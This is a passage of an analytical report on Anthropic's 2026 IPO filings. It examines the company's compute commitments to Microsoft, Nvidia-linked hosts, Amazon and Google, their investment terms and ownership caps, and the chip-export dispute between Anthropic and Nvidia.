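Anthropic's listing documents contain much more about the money from its other suppliers. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) counted five financing agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google and the chip company Broadcom among the 33 exhibits to the October prospectus. The agreements include the milestones that release further money from Google and Amazon, although Anthropic blacked out many of the numbers. Rijo lists no financing agreement with Microsoft or Nvidia. Both may have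 finished paying by October 2026, or Anthropic may not have considered the remaining commitment important enough to require filing the contract, which would be understandable when Google alone could still owe it $30 billion.

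## Microsoft and the Azure contract

According to the prospectus, Anthropic signed a contract in November 2025 that commits it to spend at least $44.9 billion on Azure. Anthropic and Microsoft had put the purchase at $30 billion when they announced it that month, and they left unclear whether the contract set a minimum spend.

### From $30 billion to $44.9 billion and beyond

The contract's dates and size changed as Anthropic amended the prospectus. In the original filing of October 26, 2026, the commitment ran through May 2033, as Zinner reports. In the November 2 amendment, the minimum spending runs from November 2026 to June 2033, according to Sean. Anthropic added purchases in the November 10 amendment. ServerNews' *Anthropic арендовала у Microsoft ИИ-мощности ещё на $4,3 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade article that cites The Information, puts the new Azure capacity at $4.3 billion and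 the new total at $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion. 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), a short Chinese news item, gives the total as $49.2 billion, which is the earlier minimum plus the full $4.3 billion.

| Document | Azure commitment | Period of minimum spending | Average per year | Share of Anthropic's total commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, November 18, 2025 | $30 billion | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown |
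| Prospectus, October 26, 2026 | At least $44.9 billion | Through May 2033 | Unknown | Total left blank |
| Amendment, November 2, 2026 | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | 5.0% |
| Amendment, November 10, 2026 | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | To 2033 | $7.1 billion to $7.4 billion | 5.2% to 5.5% |

The yearly averages spread the money evenly over the 80 months from November 2026 to June 2033. Real payments will probably start lower and rise, because Microsoft is delivering the capacity in stages. The last column shows the Azure contract as a share of everything Anthropic has promised to spend on computing and infrastructure, $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. Some of those commitments run to 2045, long after the Azure contract ends, so Microsoft's share of payments in the next few years is somewhat higher. EconoTimes reports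 that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. If the Azure payments were spread evenly, those due by then would be 6 or 7 percent of that amount.

ServerNews does not explain the $2 billion range in the latest Azure total. According to 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its new commitments to Microsoft and Google over the past month came to about $10 billion. Google's minimum had grown by $7.1 billion since the October filing, which leaves roughly $3 billion for Microsoft. That is in the middle of the range, but "about $10 billion" is too rough a figure to narrow it.

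Neither Zinner nor Sean explains why the Azure commitment rose from $30 billion to $44.9 billion. The most likely reason is that Anthropic also agreed to contract additional capacity of up to one gigawatt. If it later took up part of that capacity, the minimum would have risen. The purchase disclosed on November 10 shows that the commitment can grow in this way.

Anthropic is very unlikely to have taken up the whole gigawatt, though. Even the full increase since the announcement, $19.2 billion at most, is about half of the $35 billion or more that Huang estimates a gigawatt's equipment would cost. Microsoft could rent the machines to someone else after 2033, but most of them would be several years old by then.

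The higher figure could also reflect an agreement to rent a different kind of chip. The Information reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was in talks to use AI chips designed by Microsoft. But talks are weak evidence of a deal, and the reports on the prospectus do not connect them with the higher figure.

### What Anthropic owes, and when it can leave

Anthropic owes the minimum "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted by Zinner, so it must pay even if demand for Claude falls or another cloud offers a better price. It can end the whole contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

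The contract divides the capacity into blocks, or tranches, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. The $44.9 billion is therefore the minimum Anthropic must pay only if Microsoft delivers every tranche. Suppose there were five tranches worth $9 billion each. If Microsoft delivered all five and Anthropic used only half of the machines, Anthropic would owe the full $45 billion. If Microsoft delivered four and Anthropic cancelled the fifth, it would owe $36 billion. Anthropic bears the risk of ordering too much, but Microsoft could lose sales if it delivers late.

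In the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if its spending falls below the minimum. Zinner and Sean mention no such clause for Microsoft. This may be because Anthropic rents specific blocks of machines from Microsoft and pays for each block from delivery, whether or not it uses the machines, so there would be no shortfall to make up later.

The right to cancel late capacity is less useful when compute is scarce, because a developer that cancels has to find the same capacity elsewhere, usually at short notice and at a higher price. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that short-term compute purchases turned Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss in the third. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $34.9 billion lease with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, which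 then missed a deadline for the data center site. Either side may now end the lease, according to ServerNews, but neither has given notice, and Anthropic has said it does not currently intend to.

The right becomes more valuable if demand falls, because Anthropic would then have more capacity than it needed and could use a late tranche to reduce its bill at no cost.

Anthropic can afford the contract for now. The contract averages $6.7 billion a year, about a tenth of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, when it took in $17.0 billion. Sean puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.9 billion. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its commitments around a scenario near the 10th percentile, in which growth is lower than in about nine out of ten of the outcomes it considers possible. This should leave a wide margin if the company has judged the range of outcomes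 correctly.

Kahn reports that in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had yet to earn, less than a quarter of the Azure minimum. That minimum is only about a twentieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. The company is trying to narrow the gap between its customers' commitments and its own by offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with minimum spending.

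### Whether Microsoft is delivering on time

The minimum spending period began in November 2026, so there is almost no record yet of how well Microsoft is meeting the schedule. The best available evidence is what Microsoft told investors in late October about its data centers in general. This included delays in some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies, Sean reports.

Microsoft rents GPUs because it can't build data centers fast enough to meet demand. It pays specialist cloud companies for the use of machines in their buildings, and can resell the computing to its own customers. If some of Anthropic's tranches depend on such machines, a construction delay at one of these companies could leave Anthropic without capacity. Microsoft would lose revenue, and Anthropic could cancel the tranche.

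The delays seem to have reduced Microsoft's spending. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, reports capital spending of $45.2 billion for the quarter ended September 30, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Sean links the lower figure to the late GPU capacity. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft was also reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds. One specialist AI cloud, IREN, had just moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue into 2027.

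Sean treats the delays as a risk to the contract but does not name a tranche that Microsoft has missed, and none of this shows that Anthropic's capacity is late. Microsoft is also adding capacity. It opened 24 data centers in the quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), and about three quarters of its capital spending, or about $34 billion, went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors and GPUs. That is almost enough to equip a gigawatt on Huang's estimate. It is unclear how much of this capacity Microsoft will set aside for Anthropic, because it also has to supply OpenAI, its other Azure customers and its own products.

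### Microsoft as a customer of Anthropic

Microsoft also buys Claude from Anthropic for its own products. It promised to keep Claude in products including GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own AI assistants. These purchases are separate from the sale of Claude to Azure customers through Foundry.

Microsoft's promise is much weaker than Anthropic's. If Copilot's users preferred another model, Microsoft could keep this promise while buying very little from Anthropic.

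Zinner lists Microsoft among the suppliers that buy Anthropic's models but gives no figure for its spending. According to Kahn, business customers who pay by usage brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $26 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft would have to account for roughly a quarter of that to spend as much on Claude as Anthropic will spend on Azure in an average year. It could therefore be one of Anthropic's largest customers and still receive far more money from Anthropic than it paid.

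Microsoft's purchases may well be growing, because people are using Copilot much more. Nadella told investors in October 2026 that its daily users had increased by almost 50 percent in one quarter and more than fivefold in a year, 陆 reports. However, Copilot also runs on OpenAI's models, so those figures don't show how much Microsoft buys from Anthropic. Microsoft is also developing its own models, called MAI, for which it published a code of conduct in September. If MAI models become good enough for routine requests, Copilot could keep growing while Microsoft buys less from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

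### Why Microsoft backs a rival of OpenAI

Microsoft has a much larger stake in OpenAI, about 27 percent in October 2025 and about 25 percent by June 2026, so its support for Anthropic looks like a conflict. Nadella's public explanation was that customers want a choice of models.

Microsoft benefits from having a choice of models, because they have different strengths and their ranking can change within months. It sells AI assistants to most large businesses and would lose customers if it were tied to a model that had fallen behind. Being able to switch also helps Microsoft bargain. If OpenAI asks for a higher price, Microsoft can send more of Copilot's requests to Claude, and the threat alone may be enough to keep the price down. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models the same way when it negotiates with Anthropic.

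But Microsoft was already using Claude in Copilot as an ordinary customer, so it did not need a stake in Anthropic to get these benefits. In November 2025 it mainly gained a large Azure customer. Microsoft pledged at most $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to spend at least nine times as much on Azure. Azure's revenue was $33.2 billion in the September quarter, and at that pace an average year of the contract equals about 5 percent of its annual revenue. The contract also makes Azure a little less dependent on OpenAI, whose additional $250 billion commitment was once more than eight times the size of Anthropic's and is now a little more than five times as large.

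The main objection is that Microsoft is helping Anthropic take business from OpenAI, in which Microsoft has a far larger stake. If Anthropic won enough customers from OpenAI to move $100 billion of market value from one company to the other, Microsoft would lose about $25 billion on its OpenAI shares and gain about $1 billion on its stake of roughly 1 percent in Anthropic. The Anthropic shares are therefore almost useless as insurance against trouble at OpenAI. Any real protection has to come from Azure, which earns money from Anthropic's growth, and from Copilot, which can use whichever model is better.

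How much Microsoft harms OpenAI by supporting Anthropic depends on what Anthropic would have done without that support. The money probably made little difference, because other investors would very likely have taken Microsoft's place. If Microsoft paid $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion in February 2026, as its reported gain suggests, it provided about 8 percent of the Series G. In May, Anthropic raised more than twice as much as it had in the entire Series G.

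The computing capacity is harder to replace than Microsoft's investment. Every developer was short of GPUs in 2026, and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term contracts because it could not get enough from its regular suppliers. Azure capacity worth $44.9 billion therefore helps Anthropic compete with OpenAI far more than the investment does. When GPUs arrive late, however, Microsoft has to choose between giving them to Anthropic and using them for OpenAI, Copilot and the MAI models. It has a larger financial interest in all three of those than in Anthropic. Anthropic could cancel a tranche that Microsoft failed to deliver, which would save it money but leave it without the GPUs.

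## Nvidia as investor and chip supplier

Besides a chance to buy shares, the November 2025 agreement gave Nvidia its first close engineering partnership with Anthropic, which had relied heavily on chips from Amazon and Google. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* points out that Anthropic's deals with those two companies could have made Nvidia less prominent over time. By September 2026, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO, sources say*, a Reuters story, described Anthropic as relying heavily on Nvidia's GPUs. The compute shortage probably contributed more to this reliance than the partnership did, because Anthropic was renting almost any good capacity it could find.

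### Fitting Claude to Nvidia's machines

The agreement names two systems, Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Each combines general-purpose processors (Grace or Vera) with GPUs (Blackwell or Rubin). In the NVL72 version, one rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and the links between the GPUs are fast enough that a program can treat them almost as a single very large chip. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Vera Rubin, the newer generation, had shipped, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists Azure among the clouds receiving it.

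The links matter because a large model doesn't fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A Blackwell GPU in these racks has a little under 200 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 11 of them, and more in practice, because the GPUs also store the conversations in progress. Engineers decide which GPU holds which part of the model, and if they divide it badly, some GPUs sit idle waiting for others.

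Engineers can also store each parameter in fewer bytes. Blackwell GPUs can calculate with half-byte numbers, which would shrink the same model to 500 gigabytes, or three GPUs. The model would also answer faster, because a GPU has to read parameters from memory for every word or part of a word it produces, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. But less precise numbers can make the answers worse, so engineers have to test which parts of the model work well with them. They also rewrite the kernels, the short programs that carry out the model's most common calculations, because kernels written for Google's or Amazon's chips won't run on an Nvidia GPU.

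Fitting chips to models takes much longer, because Nvidia settles most of a chip's design years before selling it. For example, Anthropic can tell Nvidia how long its customers' requests are getting or how often its models are waiting for memory. Nvidia can then decide whether to devote more of a future chip's limited area and power to memory, links or arithmetic. Other developers give Nvidia similar information. Without the partnership, Anthropic would have shared its information mainly with Amazon and Google, which design competing chips.

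### How Anthropic's spending reaches Nvidia

Anthropic buys very little hardware itself. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by June 30 it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. With Nvidia-based capacity, the host usually buys the GPUs, as Microsoft does for Azure. Nvidia gets paid at the time of that purchase, which can be years before Anthropic has paid all its rent. Anthropic's promise to pay still matters to Nvidia because it helps hosts borrow the money for the chips.

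| Host | Size of Anthropic's commitment | What could end or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | At least $44.9 billion in the October 2026 prospectus | Anthropic may cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Nscale may fail to raise the money to build |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Lambda may fail to secure its data center site |

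SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the largest of these hosts. Its first deal with Anthropic, in May 2026, included more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus 1 data center, according to IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026). Further deals through October raised the deals' maximum value from about $45 billion to $120.5 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

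Anthropic may end up paying far less than the maximum. Neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that Anthropic could be out of one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Even at the full monthly rate, it would then owe less than $19 billion for December through May. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop this capacity first, because it costs more than Anthropic's other lines and is the only one that either side can end on such short notice.

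Forlini writes that Nvidia would not have to return any money if Anthropic left, because SpaceX already owns the GPUs. But SpaceX would need new tenants for them and would have less reason to order more. Nvidia would also be hurt as a SpaceX shareholder. It had invested in Musk's AI company xAI before xAI merged into SpaceX, and SpaceX is now among Nvidia's listed holdings, according to *“AI界央行”英伟达，钱都流向哪了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. An unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has reported that this customer is Anthropic.

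Nscale, a two-year-old London company, shows how Nvidia can help pay for its own sales. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems for six years at Nscale's campus in West Virginia. The chips begin coming online in late 2027, according to *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the site in March but withdrew over the summer.

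Nscale had revenue of only $140.6 million in the first half of 2026 and lost $1.02 billion, so it has to raise most of the construction money. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* that it will issue at least $1 billion of convertible notes to Nvidia. The contract requires Nscale only to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing. If Nscale can't borrow enough, Anthropic doesn't get the capacity and Nvidia doesn't sell the chips.

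Nvidia has also invested in Lambda. Anthropic agreed to its Lambda lease in August, and Reuters first reported the investment talks in September. This order makes it doubtful that Anthropic signed the lease in response to Nvidia's promise to buy $10 billion of shares at the November listing, as press reports cited by 财联社 claim. The companies could have been talking privately earlier, but the public record doesn't connect the two deals.

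### What a gigawatt costs beside the $10 billion pledge

The Nscale campus offers a check on Huang's estimate of what a gigawatt costs. Planning documents put the full campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, Stanciuc writes, of which $47 billion is for chips. The finished campus would reach about 1.35 gigawatts:

chip cost per gigawatt = $47 billion ÷ 1.35 ≈ $35 billion

This is close to Huang's figure of $35 billion or more for chips, networking and storage. Nvidia's maximum pledge of $10 billion would therefore pay for about 29 percent of the chips for one gigawatt of computing capacity.

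Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 25, 2026. At that margin, a $35 billion sale brings in about $26 billion of gross profit, so Nvidia would earn back $10 billion by selling equipment for a little under 0.4 gigawatts. The real figure is somewhat higher, because other manufacturers may supply part of the equipment and Nvidia still has to pay for research and taxes. The chips for Anthropic's 460 megawatts at Nscale should cost about $16 billion, which suggests that one lease of that size would be roughly enough to earn back the $10 billion.

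On this arithmetic, Nvidia could lose its entire investment in Anthropic and still come out ahead, but only if the investment brought in sales that Nvidia would not otherwise have made. In 2026 it often may not have, because chips were scarce and some suppliers, such as SpaceX, already had their GPUs when Anthropic sought capacity. The $10 billion also bought shares that may be worth much more than Nvidia paid, so the deal makes more sense as an investment that also helps sales than as a discount on chips.

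### Nvidia's reasons for investing in AI developers

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Nvidia's finance department said these investments focused on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies". Huang had earlier said that Nvidia invested in developers to get more of them using CUDA and to own part of companies he expected to become extremely valuable.

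Nvidia invested much more in OpenAI than in Anthropic. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round, well below the $100 billion maximum in its earlier letter of intent. Huang told a Morgan Stanley conference in March that this might be Nvidia's last investment in OpenAI, and that its investment in Anthropic would probably be its last in that company too. He explained that both companies were expected to go public, which would end the chance to invest privately.

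Nvidia nevertheless invested in Anthropic's listing. In September it was considering up to $10 billion as an anchor investor, a buyer that commits to shares before the company markets them widely, and it promised that amount in November. The Straits Times notes that an anchor investor can make other investors more confident. Nvidia had good reason to want the offering to succeed, because Anthropic would spend much of the money on compute.

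Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private life, according to *Nvidia releases quarterly earnings, suggests future plans after Jensen Huang's resignation* (Revell, 2026). Kress, now interim chief executive, told analysts that returning money to shareholders was a "super top priority" and that helping Nvidia's suppliers expand was another. She was more cautious about financing customers' data centers, saying it took a lot of work to know whether those were the right investments. Analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that he expects Kress to continue Huang's strategy with "a little more conservatism".

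### The dispute over chip exports to China

Anthropic and Nvidia have publicly disagreed for years about whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 Anthropic's post *Securing America's Compute Advantage* urged the US government to tighten its export controls and spend more on enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and argued that the United States could not win in AI by manipulating regulators.

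Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have excellent researchers but can't make enough advanced chips, so restricting their access to chips is the most effective way to slow them down. Amodei believes that powerful AI could give a government a decisive military advantage, and that a larger American lead would leave more time to make the technology safe.

Nvidia argues that the controls strengthen the companies they are supposed to hold back. If Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips, they will buy from Huawei and other domestic manufacturers, which can use the revenue to improve their products. Those developers will also stop writing software for CUDA. In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure" and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

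Much depends on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can catch up, and whether access to Nvidia's chips would make them try less hard. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the strictest controls, which weakens Nvidia's case that sales would keep China dependent. A shortage of chips also limits Chinese developers immediately, whereas building a competitive chip industry takes many years. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a financial interest in their positions, because Nvidia wants to sell more chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

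The argument over chip sales to China continued after Nvidia's pledge. A few weeks later, in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a GPU one generation older than Blackwell, to approved customers in China. Amodei attacked the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, comparing it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Three weeks later, Anthropic closed the Series G, which included part of the money Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged.

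Amodei spoke out while Nvidia's investment was still subject to closing conditions, which is good evidence that the pledge did not secure Anthropic's agreement. Nvidia didn't change its position either. Even the full $10 billion would have bought only 2.6 percent of Anthropic at the Series G price, giving Nvidia little power over the company. Nvidia's influence over who gets scarce chips could be a stronger form of pressure, although it sells mostly to Anthropic's hosts. In its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data center computing chips in China.

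### AMD's version of the exchange

In July 2026 AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, made a similar deal with Anthropic. It covers two gigawatts of compute, and AMD may invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That is at most $2.5 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion for Nvidia's initial gigawatt. AMD would receive shares in Anthropic, whereas in October 2025 it won OpenAI as a customer by giving OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installed AMD's chips.

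According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's amended prospectus makes the AMD deal conditional on "certain pricing, financing and other purchase and capacity terms". If the companies agree on these terms, Anthropic will have a second large source of GPUs and more leverage when it negotiates for Nvidia-based capacity. It will also have more engineering to do, because CUDA kernels don't run directly on AMD's chips.

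## Amazon and Alphabet as continuing backers

Amazon and Google began investing in Anthropic in 2023, before Microsoft and Nvidia made their pledges in November 2025, and both put in far more money afterward. Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time Anthropic listed in November 2026. Google, which Alphabet owns, had invested about $23 billion and bought another $10 billion of shares at the listing, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Much more is public about the terms of their investments than about the terms of Microsoft's and Nvidia's.

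Amazon invested its first $8.0 billion through convertible notes. It made the agreements in 2023 and 2024 and paid in installments until late 2025, according to a quarterly report from Amazon (2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the listing price of $83, each dollar lent at the lower conversion price was convertible into almost $40 of stock.

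Less is known about Google's early payments. *Anthropic follow the money*, an unofficial compilation, puts them at more than $3 billion, plus a $750 million convertible note.

### The April 2026 headlines

In April 2026 both companies announced much larger sums. Amazon would invest up to $25 billion more (The Next Web, *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*), and Google up to $40 billion. Anthropic's October prospectus shows up to $15 billion still to come from Amazon and up to $20 billion from Google. By then the two companies had paid most of the difference between the April maximums and these remaining amounts.

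Amazon's $25 billion consisted of $5 billion up front and a financing facility of up to $20 billion. Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later rounds, and any such investment would reduce the facility. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon's next quarterly report lists both payments, $5 billion for Series G stock and $5 billion for Series H stock, with $15 billion left in the facility.

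Part of the breakdown of Google's $40 billion has to be inferred. Google paid the first $10 billion for Series G-2 preferred stock under an agreement signed in March. That should have left $30 billion, but only $20 billion remained on June 30, even though Anthropic had not drawn on the financing. The other $10 billion almost certainly went into the Series H, as the hyperscaler money that did not come from Amazon. Google would then have paid $10 billion twice within a few months, which fits its total of about $23 billion. At the listing, Google used an option to buy another $10 billion of shares, which reduced the remaining financing again.

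| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Series G-2 stock | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Series H stock | $5 billion | $10 billion (inferred) |
| Shares bought at the listing | None | $10 billion |
| Still available afterward | Up to $15 billion | Up to $10 billion (by subtraction) |
| April headline | Up to $25 billion | Up to $40 billion |

Amazon did not take part in the February round, and Google very probably didn't either, although the name "Series G-2" makes it look as if both did. Amazon invested no new cash in the first quarter of 2026 and bought its G-2 stock under an agreement signed in April. Google's agreement dates from March, and its known payments leave no room for another large one.

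Amazon and Alphabet may still have paid the February price. By the end of May, Anthropic's share price had risen to roughly 2.4 times that level, so if they did, Google's $10 billion of G-2 stock would have been worth about $24 billion.

### What releases the remaining money

Amazon's last $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion. Each time Amazon delivers enough compute capacity to reach a milestone, Anthropic may draw the next $5 billion, but does not have to. The money therefore becomes available at about the time Anthropic's bills for the new capacity begin to rise. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029.

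Anthropic can request money from Google until December 2030, but it has to meet conditions under certain compute agreements with other companies, and Google can defer some of the funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target. Zinner reports that Anthropic wrote that it has historically exceeded these targets. Outsiders can't check by how much, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed.

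This makes Google's money least dependable when Anthropic is most likely to need it. If sales disappointed, Anthropic would still owe its suppliers their minimum payments, and Google could withhold funds. Amazon's facility doesn't have that weakness, but late data centers at Amazon would delay both the chips and the cash. Neither risk is pressing while Anthropic holds as much cash as it does now.

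### How an ownership cap keeps part of a note from converting

Amazon's agreements limit its ownership of Anthropic to 12 percent, and Google's limit is 14.99 percent. Each company may waive its own limit, so the limits give Anthropic little protection against a supplier that wants to own more.

To see how a cap works, suppose other investors own 880 shares of a company, and a lender has a $300 note that converts at $1 a share, with a 12 percent cap.

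1. If the whole note converted, the lender would own 300 of 1,180 shares, or 25 percent. The cap forbids this.
2. The lender can convert 120 shares' worth, because 120 out of 1,000 is exactly 12 percent. The other $180 remains a loan.
3. The company then sells 88 new shares to the public. The lender's 120 shares are now only 11 percent of 1,088.
4. That makes room for 12 more shares, since 132 out of 1,100 is again 12 percent. The lender converts another $12 of the note, and $168 remains.

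In general:

maximum shares for the lender = others' shares × 0.12 ÷ 0.88

An ordinary shareholder with 12 percent would have fallen to 11 percent in step 3, and would have had to buy new shares at the current price to return to 12 percent. The lender returns to 12 percent by converting old debt at $1 a share, so it has cheap protection against dilution as long as part of the note remains.

Amazon is in this position on a far larger scale. According to figures from the final prospectus, cited in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon went into the listing with $6.2 billion of notes, convertible into 1.84 billion shares. Only 293 million of those shares fitted under the cap, so the notes for the other 1.55 billion became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

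Amazon could own 14.6 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares after the listing, despite the 12 percent cap, because the cap uses a different share count. *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* (董, 2026) describes the cap as a percentage of "partially diluted" stock, which would include some shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were exactly 12 percent of that count, the count would be about 16.1 billion. This is plausible, because it lies between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors get by adding every share Anthropic might still issue.

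Amazon could have waived the cap and converted all its notes, which would have given it 23.6 percent, but it chose not to. Amazon loses little by waiting because it keeps its claim on the shares, although the notes earn no interest. If any notes reached maturity unconverted, Anthropic would repay only the sum Amazon had lent, either in cash or, if Amazon preferred, by cancelling money Amazon owed it under their commercial agreements. The rollover notes represent a little over $5 billion of lending, while the shares they convert into were worth about $128 billion at the listing price, so Amazon would surely waive the cap before letting them mature unconverted.

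Google ended up with 13.4 percent at the listing, which was below its cap, so it did not need a rollover note. If its $10 billion purchase had taken it over the cap, Google would have received fewer shares and a note for the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

Google has had to keep buying stock to stay at that level. Court documents showed that it owned roughly 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, and it has since bought about $30 billion of stock, if the Series H inference is right. Outsiders could easily miss this before the prospectus appeared. 董 cites an analyst at the data company PitchBook who thought dilution had reduced Google's stake to about 5.6 percent.

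### What the February round did for Amazon

Amazon put no money into the February round, but the new share price gave it a gain larger than Nvidia's pledge. Amazon (2026) reported pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion on Anthropic for the first quarter of 2026, of which $12.3 billion came from revaluing preferred stock.

The revaluation follows the same accounting rule that produced Microsoft's $3.2 billion gain later in the year, with the new price taken from the Series G. Amazon carried the preferred stock at $14.8 billion at the end of 2025. The revaluation added $12.3 billion, or 83 percent, close to the 91 percent rise in Anthropic's value before new money, from $183 billion to $350 billion. New shares issued between the two rounds could easily explain the difference.

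The other $4.5 billion came from converting notes. Amazon's balance sheet implies that it exchanged about $0.4 billion of notes for preferred stock worth about $4.9 billion. Most of that gain arose before the February round. Amazon had already recorded it on the notes, but accounting rules keep gains on such notes out of profit until the holder converts or sells them.

Amazon's remaining notes were worth $42.2 billion on March 31. Excluding the converted part, their value hardly changed during the quarter. Amazon takes expected share sales into account when it estimates the notes' value, so its December estimate probably already reflected the higher price. It could not revalue its preferred stock at that price until the round took place.

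Amazon has reported a gain on its investment in Anthropic after each large round. Amazon (2025) reported a gain of $9.5 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of other income for the second quarter of 2026, primarily from Anthropic.

| Quarter | Pre-tax gain included in Amazon's profit | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $3.3 billion | Conversion of notes |
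| July to September 2025 | $9.5 billion | Probably the Series F |
| January to March 2026 | $16.8 billion | Series G, and conversion of notes |
| April to June 2026 | Most of $53.4 billion | Probably the Series H |

None of these gains brought in cash. In the twelve months to March 2026, Amazon's free cash flow was only $1.2 billion because it spent heavily on data centers and equipment.

By September 30, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that the notes made up $146.2 billion of this and the preferred stock $92.5 billion. The two valuation methods now gave very different values per share: about $79 for each share the notes could convert into, and about $56 for the preferred stock, a little less than the $58.90 Series H price (adjusted for a later share split). The notes had gained about $48 billion in three months as the listing approached, while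 the preferred stock had barely moved because there had been no new funding round. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did.

Nobody outside Alphabet can do the same calculation for Google's stake. Lichtenberg writes that Alphabet has reported a $117 billion unrealized gain on it, but Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company" and don't give the size of the position.

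### What Anthropic must spend with each

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes both sums regardless of how much it uses. These commitments average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon, compared with $6.7 billion for Azure.

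Anthropic also plans to buy more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms, so Anthropic leaves the purchase out of its table of commitments. Because Google is only one of the suppliers, adding the whole estimate to Google's $121.3 billion would overstate what it will receive.

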